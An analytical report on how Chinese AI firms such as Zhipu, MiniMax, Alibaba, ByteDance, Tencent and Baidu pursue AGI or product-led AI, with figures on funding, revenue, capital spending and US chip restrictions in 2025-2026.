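In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, alleging that the company had helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with US technology, and officials usually refuse it. American companies can still use Zhipu's models. In June 2026 the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi.

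Zhipu has also used US restrictions to promote its models. It announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, days after US officials had briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models. "Frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people," it wrote. It has been courting governments that want AI they can run on their own hardware. GLM-5.2, which has a million-token context, suits them because anyone can download its weights and use them commercially under an MIT licence.

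### Tang's letter and Zhipu's share price

GLM-5.2 made Zhipu one of the most valuable AI companies in the world for a few weeks. The model ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of web development, and by 22 June the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). On 11 July Tang wrote to staff that Zhipu would spend the next two years on a plan called "Touch High" and would not seek quick returns from applications. He wrote that the goal was AGI, that short-term gains and industry fashions were incidental to it, and that falling short would be failure.

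The National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (2026) describes Zhipu's four-part plan. The first part is long tasks, in which a model would split a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of steps and remember what it learned on the way. The second is large teams of specialised agents that check each other's code and share out resources. In the third, models would train themselves on data they generate by competing with one another, and would rewrite their own code in a sealed environment. The fourth part is safety.

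Tang has described AGI in two ways. *智譜丨唐傑* (Now Finance, 2026) reports that he sees the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity as the mark of AGI, and that he expects superintelligence to follow. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) quotes him describing AGI as "the aggregation of all human intelligence". A system could meet the second description by bringing together everything people know, yet fail the first because it could never come up with a theory like relativity. The first is also far more demanding than most companies' definitions, because hardly any human would meet it.

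*智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reads the letter as a message to the stock market. MiniMax's shares had just collapsed as investors began to value it like an ordinary software company, by its sales and customer retention. Tang hardly mentioned coding, the business that had made Zhipu's shares rise. The commentary concludes that he wanted investors to see Zhipu as an AGI company before they labeled it a coding company.

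The timing of the letter does look deliberate, but Tang didn't invent the research programme to rescue the share price. He had already talked about memory, continual learning and self-improvement in January, when Zhipu's shares had only just begun trading. The letter also made no changes to the existing business. In September Zhipu raised its forecast for recurring revenue, which suggests it was still interested in sales.

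Zhipu's dependence on the stock market is a more serious problem for the plan. Moonshot released K3 within a week of the letter, and Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days. The shares started trading at HK$116.20 in January, reached HK$2,980 on 26 June and closed at HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Zhipu raised its $5 billion in September, about $2 billion of it from new shares and the rest from convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. At the June price, it could have raised the same $2 billion by issuing roughly a quarter as many shares. A listed lab can raise large sums quickly, but the terms depend on how its models compare with its rivals' at the time. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that Zhipu also planned to list in mainland China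 and spend the proceeds on pursuing AGI.

### MiniMax: an AGI company with a consumer business

MiniMax, whose motto is "Intelligence with Everyone", has tried harder than its rivals to reach ordinary people directly. Besides Talkie, it offers Hailuo, which generates video from a description or a picture. It trains separate models for text, voice and video. About 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China, and Cheng notes that it prioritized foreign users from the start.

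MiniMax's business fits AGI research less well than Zhipu's or Moonshot's does. People who chat with a character on Talkie want it to be quick and entertaining, and may not notice if it gets better at mathematics. A company could learn a good deal about the physical world from building a video generator, but Liang thinks video is off the main path to AGI. So MiniMax's consumer revenue and the intelligence of its language models can each increase without the other increasing much.

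MiniMax has been adding customers who care more about intelligence. Its M2 model, released with open weights in October 2025, became popular with foreign developers because it was fast and cheap. The later M3 continues in that direction, using 23 billion parameters per token, compared with 40 to 55 billion for GLM-5.2 and two other open-weight models, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026).

MiniMax's shares dropped sharply in early July 2026, when the first investors became free to sell, six months after the listing. Huxiu's commentary also attributes the drop to disappointing model updates and a general retreat from expensive AI stocks. On 10 July MiniMax was worth about HK$84 billion, while Zhipu was worth HK$731 billion. That day MiniMax was raising about $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, and its founder, Yan Junjie, wrote to staff that he would take no salary until the company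 achieved AGI. The shares fell another 17% on the next trading day.

Companies define AGI as they like, so Yan can end the salary pledge whenever he chooses, and a founder's wealth is mostly in shares anyway. His promise to give away shares means more. He said he would give long-serving staff some of his own shares over four years, equal to 4% of the company and worth about $430 million at that day's price, and put another 1% towards open-source development. This gives researchers a reason to stay, but investors can't infer from it whether they will be working on AGI or on the next version of Hailuo.

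### StepFun: models for other companies' devices

StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, also says his goal is AGI. He considers multimodality (handling images, sound and video as well as text) a necessary step towards it, which is close to Tang's idea of joined senses. By the end of 2025 StepFun had released 29 models, most of them multimodal.

According to Caixin, StepFun supplies the phone makers Honor, OPPO and ZTE and has stayed out of the contest for consumer apps. An assistant built into a phone has to read the screen and understand speech, so StepFun's multimodal research is immediately useful to these customers. StepFun also avoids the advertising costs that hurt Kimi. However, the phone maker controls the relationship with the user and can replace StepFun's model with one from Alibaba or ByteDance, which also want their models on phones.

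StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and made Yin Qi, a co-founder of the face-recognition company Megvii, its chairman. It is the hardest of the four companies to judge because it has published no financial accounts comparable to Zhipu's or MiniMax's.

### Why Baichuan and 01.AI dropped out

Two of the six startups that the Chinese press used to call the "AI Tigers" moved away from building general models before R1 appeared. 01.AI, founded by the investor and former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training foundation models in mid-2024 and turned to AI for particular industries, such as games and law. Baichuan, run by Wang Xiaochuan, the former head of the search engine Sogou, began cutting spending on base models at the end of 2024 to concentrate on healthcare.

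Caixin attributes the startups' retreat into narrower markets to cost. A general model costs the same to train whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and the developer has to pay again for each generation. A model slightly worse than the best free one is almost worthless, and by 2024 Alibaba and DeepSeek were giving good models away. A company in healthcare or law could build on one of those and spend its money on doctors, lawyers and specialised data. Giving up general models was therefore a reasonable decision for a startup without billions to spend, although it would then rely on others for any progress towards AGI.

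The companies that stayed needed investors who would tolerate very large losses. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters. These figures may overstate the cash spent, because such losses can include accounting charges triggered by a rise in a startup's valuation. Even so, neither company was close to paying for its research out of sales.

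| | Sales | New capital in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $300 million a year, at the June 2026 rate | Over $2 billion in May, $3.5 billion in July |
| Zhipu | $106 million in 2025 | $558 million in January, about $5 billion in September |
| MiniMax | Several hundred million yuan a year, according to Huxiu | $619 million in January, about $2 billion in July |
| StepFun | Not published | Over 5 billion yuan in January |

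Moonshot's two funding rounds raised about 18 times its annual sales at the June rate. The products matter mainly because they show investors that people want the models, which persuades investors to pay for the research. In this respect the four startups are closer to DeepSeek than their strategies suggest. If investors lost interest, the startups could fall back on their revenue, but it wouldn't pay for another generation of frontier models at 2026 levels of spending.

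## Alibaba: superintelligence as the reason to build cloud computing

Alibaba has a source of money that the startups lack. Its shopping businesses bring in over 70% of its revenue, and they made an adjusted operating profit of 38.9 billion yuan (about $5.8 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). But the core of that business has almost stopped growing. The advertising fees and commissions that Alibaba collects from merchants fell 5% over the year, and would have risen only 1% without a change in how it accounts for subsidies, while cloud revenue rose 53%.

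Alibaba has sold cloud computing since 2009. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), who became chief executive in 2023 and also runs the cloud business, made cloud computing central to how the company describes itself. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), Wu told Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference, in 2024 that generative AI's greatest potential lay in taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one, not in one or two new phone apps. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. At Apsara that September, Wu said the goal of this spending was superintelligence.

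### Wu's argument

Wu divides the development of AI into three stages, which 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, explains:

- Emergence of intelligence, in which AI learns from people. The knowledge that people put on the internet gave models general abilities, including reasoning.
- Autonomous action, in which AI assists people by using tools and writing code. Wu thinks the industry is here now. He calls natural language the source code of the AI era, because a user only has to describe a need and the model works out the logic and operates the software.
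- Self-iteration, in which AI improves itself and surpasses people.

The last stage requires AI to learn from raw data about the real world. For example, a model trained on the sensor readings from every engine might find a pattern in engine failures that no engineer had noticed and that is therefore missing from repair manuals.

Wu said that AGI now looked certain but was only a beginning. English reports differ on what he expects from it. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* reports that AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, while Zhang (2025), in *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, reports that it would automate up to 80% of existing jobs, which is a much bigger claim. Superintelligence would go further and provide "super scientists" and "super engineers" to work on problems such as disease and climate change.

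Six weeks later Wu named the second stage AGI and said the world was at the very beginning of it. Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, introduces the speech by calling AGI "a present reality", which overstates what Wu says in the transcript. Even so, Wu's AGI starts with agents that already exist, a far lower bar than the one Tang Jie set with the theory of relativity. Wu put superintelligence "far in the future".

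Wu argues that if agents do most digital work, people will reach their software through a model, which makes the model a kind of operating system. GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025) reports that he expects models to take over the position between the user and the tools, not to replace Windows or Linux. He sees the cloud as the computer this operating system needs.

He said token use was doubling every two or three months, which would increase it 16- to 64-fold in a year. He expected the world to spend more than $4 trillion on AI over five years. He thought only five or six cloud platforms would be left at the end, and Alibaba intends to be one of them.

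Most of Alibaba's case for building cloud computing would hold without superintelligence. Agents that book trips and repair software would still use compute, and data centres would still be expensive. The prediction of five or six cloud platforms is weaker. Governments that distrust foreign clouds can keep national ones in business, and a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as many of Zhipu's customers do. Alibaba's open models make that easier.

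### How the parts fit together

Alibaba calls its approach "full-stack", meaning it designs the chips, runs the data centres, trains the models and owns the products that use them.

The chips, AI processors called Zhenwu, come from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. More than 650 outside customers had used them through Alibaba Cloud by the summer, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). It also cites the research firm Omdia, which put Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market in 2025 at 38.1%, the largest of any company.

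The open-weight Qwen models help bring customers to that cloud. TechNode reported in 2025 that Wu wanted Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era". Google gives Android away and earns money from the services that come with it. Similarly, a developer can download a small Qwen model for free, adapt it, and rent Alibaba's servers once their product has users. By November 2025, developers had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 variants. But the weights can run on any cloud, so Alibaba still has to win the developer's hosting business.

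The Qwen app lets people shop using the models. A user can ask for running shoes under 400 yuan, and the app can search Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, and place the order. The user pays through Alipay, which belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Alibaba can earn a commission on the sale, and it says that feedback from such use improves its models.

Alibaba also says that 250 million people have had their first AI-driven shopping experience through the app. That figure includes everyone who tried it once, so it doesn't show that people now shop this way. 饶 reports that merchants have complained about the tools meant for them, saying that AI-made product pictures were distorted and that some functions cost extra.

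### Who pays for it

In the March quarter of 2026, AI products brought in about 9 billion yuan, which Alibaba (2026) reports was 30% of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers. Two quarters later the figure had doubled.

| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| All cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Adjusted profit of the cloud division | 5.6 | 8.8 |
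| Adjusted loss of the AI labs and apps | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Net profit | 10.4 | 64.4 |

Alibaba's cloud business makes money, but its labs and apps lose more than the cloud earns. The labs and apps had only 4.4 billion yuan of revenue in the September quarter, and every question to the Qwen app uses compute. The cloud's profit also somewhat overstates how well it is doing, because Alibaba spreads the cost of a chip over several years, so most of what it spent in 2026 will reduce profits later.

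The jump in net profit came largely from interest and investment gains rather than AI products or shopping. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) points out that these gains came to 73.3 billion yuan, more than the whole profit, and that Alibaba didn't say which investments had gained. Without such items, profit was 19.9 billion yuan, 92% more than a year earlier, when Alibaba was fighting a price war in food delivery. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, compares the 35 billion yuan that Alibaba spent on that war in one quarter with the 50.5 billion it put into AI infrastructure a year later. The comparison shows Alibaba's change of direction, although the AI spending, unlike the subsidies, left it with data centres.

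Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba would spend more than the planned 380 billion yuan, and in May 2026 the company said it would spend far more. Spending in the two quarters in the table totaled 118 billion yuan. Three years at that rate would cost about 710 billion, nearly double the plan, although part of the increase is due to higher prices for chip components.

Alibaba can afford this for a while. It had 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, enough for about three years of outflows at the recent rate, ignoring its debts. It also sold about HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Shareholders have become less enthusiastic. The shares rose 6.3% to HK$169.40 on the morning of Wu's superintelligence speech, but traded at around HK$82 on 20 November 2026.

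### A year of changes

According to 王, Alibaba changed its AI priorities about once a quarter in 2026. It began the year spending heavily to make the Qwen app the place people go for AI. At the end of the first quarter, it set up a business group called Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) and turned to selling tokens. In the second quarter, it concentrated on making money from its cloud and on a few valuable uses, such as office work. In the third quarter, it prioritized its own chips.

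The company also merged T-Head into its cloud business and combined its model labs with the Qwen app and QwenWork, an agent for offices. The reorganization puts the researchers in the same division as the products that use their models, and lets investors see the cost of both for the first time.

Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work and was its best-known researcher abroad, resigned in March. His departure hasn't visibly slowed the releases. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, within three months of its predecessor and published the weights. The next flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed. It also has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026).

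By closing the flagship, Alibaba returned to its usual practice of giving away its smaller models and selling access to the largest. The open Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. The practice suits a cloud company because free models attract developers, and those who want the best model have to rent it from Alibaba. Even when Wu argued in his speech that open models would create far more value than closed ones, as GMT8 Press reported, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was closed.

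### The November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of the gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. Any data centre anywhere that might supply computing power to Chinese companies now needs a licence to obtain high-end AI chips. Data centres already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days to get one.

Three days later Wu told analysts that cloud revenue would probably grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year. The earlier guidance was 50%, according to 王. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Wu also said Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and cut some capital spending as a result. For comparison, Nvidia's 2025 deal with OpenAI was for at least 10 gigawatts.

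Wu kept another target, more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a 20% profit margin. The whole cloud division, including sales to the rest of Alibaba, now brings in about $37 billion a year. Four years of 30% growth, the bottom of Wu's range, would take that to about $104 billion. Because the target excludes internal sales, Alibaba needs to grow somewhat faster than that. Wu expects growth to pass 50% again in the second half of 2028.

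That recovery depends on T-Head. Its next chip, the Zhenwu V900, has three times the computing power of the current M890 and should go into mass production in early 2027. Chinese developers have usually trained models on foreign chips and run them on domestic ones, although Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was an exception. Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, and Wu expects them to handle the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027.

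After 2027, nearly all of Alibaba's new AI chips are likely to come from T-Head, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). The article also says Alibaba is moving past its heaviest period of investment, but 饶 and 钛媒体 both report Wu as saying that investment will peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Their version fits better with his forecast that cash flow will turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

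T-Head has filed confidentially to list its own shares, which could help pay for the expansion. Manufacturing may be harder to secure than money, because T-Head relies on other companies to make the chips it designs, and US rules largely prevent it from using the most advanced foreign factories.

### Alibaba and Google

Google is the closest American equivalent, because it also owns every layer from the chip to the consumer product.

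| | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Zhenwu | TPU |
| Cloud | Alibaba Cloud | Google Cloud |
| Models | Qwen | Gemini |
| Consumer products | Taobao, Tmall, Qwen app | Search, YouTube, Android, Gemini app |
| Main source of profit | Merchants' advertising and commissions | Advertising |

Google is much further along with its own chips. It has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015, trained the first Gemini on them, and can have them made in Taiwan's most advanced factories. Alibaba is also trying to move from bought chips to its own, but under pressure and with a less capable supply chain.

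Alibaba has the advantage in shopping because it owns the marketplace and can redesign it to suit its agent. Google's agents mostly have to buy from other companies' shops, and those companies may not want to let them in. But Google controls Android, while Alibaba needs phone makers and users to install its app.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when DeepMind was a research lab that already aimed to build AGI and had little to sell. Alibaba developed Qwen within its cloud business and only later made superintelligence a goal.

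### Is superintelligence the aim?

*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) takes Wu at his word. It calls his speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, in an industry that usually talks about AI as a practical tool. There is some support for this reading. Wu could have sold just as much cloud computing by talking about agents, without predicting machines that surpass people. He also plans to reserve T-Head's best chips first for developing Alibaba's own models and for a few close partners, and to buy more chips from other Chinese makers for everyday use. A company that cared only about renting out compute might have offered its best chips to the highest bidder.

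However, a better Qwen also helps Alibaba sell more cloud computing, so the chip policy makes sense whether the aim is superintelligence or cloud revenue. *Alibaba Cloud's Path to AI Native*, by Forrester, a consultancy that advises technology buyers, acknowledges that superintelligence may be distant and focuses on the practical cloud business. Wu's own targets are also commercial: $100 billion of revenue, a 20% margin, and AI investments that he expects to pay for themselves within three years. In his November 2025 speech he gave no research plan for reaching the third stage, whereas Liang is pursuing continual learning and Tang has a four-part programme.

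The cloud business therefore explains more of what Alibaba does than a belief in superintelligence does. Wu may well hold that belief, and it would make it easier to keep building when cash is flowing out. But the investment has to pay for itself in three years, so it can't depend on something "far in the future". Alibaba needs customers who will pay for agents in the meantime, and so far their number is growing quickly.

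## ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and others: AI built into existing businesses

Most of China's other large technology firms say they are building AI first to improve the products people already use, a more modest aim than Alibaba's. A startup has to win its users and can lose them, as Moonshot did, but Tencent can offer an assistant to everyone on WeChat by updating the app. WeChat had 1.45 billion monthly accounts in September 2026.

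Small improvements can also be worth a lot of money in a large business. Tencent's advertising revenue was 43 billion yuan (about $6.4 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. If AI increased that by 2% by improving ad targeting, Tencent would gain about 860 million yuan a quarter, roughly what it was earning in November from WorkBuddy, its most successful new AI product.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also argued in a January 2026 discussion, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, that a bigger model hardly improves the answer to a question like "What should I eat today?" It helps much more, he said, to know that the day is cold, which neighbourhood the user is in and what their spouse likes. Companies that already handle people's messages and purchases can give a model this context if users allow it.

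Liang Wenfeng's worry that stronger models will make products obsolete applies less to WeChat, which people use because their friends do. Stronger models are a serious threat to Baidu's kind of business, since a good assistant could do everything a search engine does.

### ByteDance: from Doubao to Seed

ByteDance still earns most of its revenue from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. An algorithm chooses which short videos each viewer sees, so machine learning was central to the company long before chatbots. ByteDance launched the Doubao assistant in August 2023. In October 2025, according to Caixin, it connected Doubao to Douyin's shopping and local services so that the assistant could show products for sale in its answers.

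In 2026 ByteDance turned towards office work. In July it was folding Lark, its workplace messaging and document software, into Doubao and its cloud unit (Stanciuc, 2026, *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*). In September its chief executive, Liang Rubo, said that agents had to be closely integrated with models and collaboration software, and promised more resources for business customers (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*). By December the company was also bringing model research, product planning and sales closer together (Lucia, 2026, *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models*).

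Stanciuc puts ByteDance's AI revenue at about $4 billion a year and calls that the most any Chinese firm has disclosed. But Alibaba reported 9 billion yuan in AI product revenue for the March quarter, which is more than $5 billion a year at that rate. The two companies probably count different things, since Alibaba's total can include revenue from customers who rent chips and run someone else's model.

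ByteDance's work is least product-driven in Seed, its research division, which says it aims to find new approaches to general intelligence. In January 2025 it started a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research, with its own compute and longer intervals between performance reviews. The first topics included new ways for models to learn and designing models and hardware together. A month later Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, left to head research at Seed.

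Seed has had trouble keeping staff. More than 70 people left in the year to April 2026, and 30 of them went to work on AI infrastructure at Tencent, according to a report summarised by DoNews. Around the start of June, another report on DoNews said that Zhou Chang, who leads Seed's work on combining text, images and video, had also taken over its robotics team. ByteDance reorganised Seed again in August.

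### Zhang Yiming's timetable

ByteDance co-founder Zhang Yiming stepped down as chief executive in 2021 but now spends much of his time on AI strategy. 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that he recently told a meeting of the company's AI staff that ByteDance could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, though not before 2029 or 2030. He also said the company should think long term and not rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

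His target date is for catching up with US labs, not for the arrival of AGI. Still, a founder who only wanted to improve Doubao would have little reason to set a target three or four years away.

Zhang reportedly blamed data for part of the gap, saying that Seed's pre-training datasets were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its frontier competitors. This can't be true of text, because large models commonly train on tens of trillions of tokens, and a thousandth of that would be far too little for a model as good as Seed's. He may have meant a particular kind of data, or he may have been misquoted.

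### Seedance and ByteDance's devices

Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, fits the product-first approach well because Douyin and TikTok need a constant supply of videos. In early 2026 a realistic Seedance clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting went viral, and Gul reports that ByteDance paused the worldwide release after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. By late March, Seedance 2.0 was available in several countries through ByteDance's video editor CapCut, with a ban on generating copyrighted material.

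Version 2.5, from 31 July, doubled the maximum length of a clip to 30 seconds. ByteDance says this version can also produce video for training robots and scenes of extreme weather for testing self-driving cars (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). If that works, video generation may matter more to AGI than Liang Wenfeng thinks. However, a generated clip of a falling cup can look right to a viewer and still get the physics wrong, and a robot trained on it would learn the mistake.

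ByteDance has also tried to put Doubao into devices, starting with earbuds in October 2024. On 1 December 2025 it unveiled a phone assistant, built into a ZTE handset, that could operate other companies' apps for the user.

### How ByteDance pays for it

Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that in early May 2026 ByteDance was planning to raise the year's capital spending by at least 25% and spend a larger share of it on Chinese chips. A report later that month put the company's 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at up to $70 billion, more than three times the estimated $21 billion for 2025, although memory chips have also become more expensive.

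ByteDance's net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, even though revenue rose about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The company kept about 17% of its revenue as profit, down from 26% in 2023. At that rate, it would earn $40 billion a year, $30 billion less than its maximum planned spending. It recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, its largest loan ever, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). ByteDance could therefore fund one year of maximum spending, but a second would require faster profit growth or more debt.

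### Tencent: rebuilding Hunyuan

Tencent makes its money from games, advertising, payments and cloud services, and was slow to build a strong model of its own. In February 2025 it began testing DeepSeek's model inside WeChat, its most important product (Fortune, 2025).

Tencent then rebuilt its Hunyuan team. In December 2025 it made Yao chief AI scientist and head of its language-model and AI-infrastructure departments. Yao, born in 1998, had studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and worked on agents at OpenAI, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026). He thinks Tencent's size helps with business software as well as consumers. A startup may have to pay people to write examples of programming work, whereas Tencent can train on what its thousands of engineers do as they write and debug code.

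Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The model had as many parameters as the preview version but received much more training, and it was the first in the series to interpret images. Two days later, before Alibaba and Zhipu released their November flagships, it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which scores agents on how they handle real tasks.

Hy4 flash followed on 16 November, with 224 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. On Tencent's own test of office work, a task costs a twentieth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Low cost matters a great deal to Tencent because it wants to offer an assistant to more than a billion people.

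### What AI has done for Tencent's products

Advertising provides the best evidence for the product-first case. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% in the third quarter, which the company partly credits to AI that recommends content, places ads inside videos and chooses when to show them. But *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) notes that the gross margin on advertising fell from 57% to 52% because of the cost of running AI and of content for short dramas. Gross profit from advertising therefore rose only 10%.

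In its results announcement, Tencent attributed an 11% rise in revenue from games in China to popular titles. Hy4 did better than the preview on tests of game development, but there is little sign yet that AI has increased game sales.

Tencent released WorkBuddy, an agent for office tasks, in March 2026. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users, who used over 100 trillion tokens a day, or around 10 million each. Its revenue had reached a rate of $500 million a year, or about 1.4 cents per million tokens. This is very little, even allowing for Tencent's low costs and for users on free plans. Alibaba charges outside customers $1.50 per million input tokens for its flagship model.

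Tencent has had less success with its chatbot, Yuanbao. It brought Yuanbao into group chats on WeChat and QQ (Caixin Global, 2026), but in November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the investment had fallen short of expectations and that the company had cut its spending on the chatbot. Tencent has shifted its attention to Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat.

| Billion yuan | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
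|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 192.9 | 207.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Capital spending | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| Cash minus debt at the end of the quarter | 102.4 | −13.7 |

Tencent's adjusted operating profit would have been 83.3 billion yuan without Hunyuan, Yuanbao, Xiaowei, WorkBuddy and the programming tool CodeBuddy. These new products therefore cost the company about 15 billion yuan in a single quarter. Free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive without large advance payments for compute, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

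Tencent's managers nevertheless called AI a matter of "life and death" on the company's anniversary in November, and told every team in the core businesses to start over for AI. Investors have been less convinced, and the company had lost 37% of its market value in 2026 by the day of the results, according to 乐天 (2026), *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低*.

Even if Tencent spends more, it may not get as much compute as before. Lau said the latest US chip rule had reduced the compute Tencent could rent or build, so the next generation of Hunyuan might take longer. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected cloud revenue to hold up because WorkBuddy and the models Tencent sells can run on unrestricted Chinese chips. If both are right, the rule will slow Tencent's research more than its products.

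### Yao's wish to build AGI

In June 2026 Yao said at a Tencent event that his "personal goal" was for China to have "a long-term AGI organization". Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, says he wanted it to combine foundational knowledge, products and frontier exploration. Yicai Global's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* reports that he also answered critics who thought Tencent had started too late, saying that AI was "a long-term game" and that ChatGPT and Claude would not be the only two super-apps.

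Hiring Yao doesn't commit Tencent to his goal. In the November results, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, talked about model quality, cost and the number of people using WorkBuddy. Yao said in June that the way forward in China was smaller models that do basic tasks more consistently, which suits WeChat better than it suits a race to AGI. He has some room to pursue both, because he works in the office of the chief executive and president and runs the teams that build the models.

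Tencent also owns part of DeepSeek, a lab that already puts AGI first. It invested about 20 billion yuan over the two funding rounds of 2026, which should give it a stake of around 3.6% if everyone in a round paid the same price. That is about 25% of what Tencent spent on capital projects in the third quarter alone. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so Tencent didn't need shares to use them, and the stake is better understood as a hedge. If open-ended research turns out to be worth more than better products, Tencent will own some of the result.

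### Baidu: the early starter

Baidu released its chatbot early, but its founder, Robin Li, has been among the most cautious about AGI. In 2024, when Elon Musk was predicting AGI by 2026, Li said that AI as smart as a human was more than ten years away. There is no sign that he has changed his mind. His speech at the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026 was about getting companies to earn something from the AI they already have.

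Li began with a complaint he hears from managers, that their token bills keep rising while revenue and profit don't. He compared AI to electricity. A factory that swaps its steam engine for an electric motor gains little until it redesigns the building around the new power source. He argued that companies should likewise let people and agents work on tasks together, record what experienced staff know, and use the results to improve the next attempt.

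A sponsored feature on Caixin's site gives examples from inside Baidu. In one, a new graduate finished in a day a job that used to take people in five roles at least ten days. The whole department's delivery time fell by 28.8%, which is a better guide to what other companies could expect. Baidu's engineers also used an automated research system to speed up its Ernie 5.5 Flash model. The system changed the code, ran experiments and kept what worked. In one test on Baidu's own chips, this made the model about 6.2 times as fast. Baidu is using AI to improve AI, much as DeepSeek hopes to, but doesn't present this as a route to AGI.

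Li used to argue that closed models were better and cheaper to use than open ones. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu made its chatbot free and connected DeepSeek's model to its search engine. On 30 June 2025 it published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. But it kept Ernie 5.0, the flagship model it unveiled that November, closed.

Baidu's online advertising, which pays for its search engine, fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Baidu* (2026). One reason is competition from other apps. Another is that Baidu redesigned its results pages around AI answers, which carried few ads at first. Users who get a full answer at the top of the page also have less reason to click on anything below it.

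Baidu says AI now brings in 53% of the revenue of its general business, which excludes its video-streaming service. This AI revenue rose 37% over the year, or by about 3.6 billion yuan, to 13.2 billion. Cloud infrastructure revenue grew by about 4 billion, but a fall in marketing revenue offset part of that growth.

| Baidu's AI revenue | Third quarter 2026, billion yuan | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
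| Cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | +94% |
| Applications | 2.6 | About flat |
| AI-based marketing | 2.4 | −15% |

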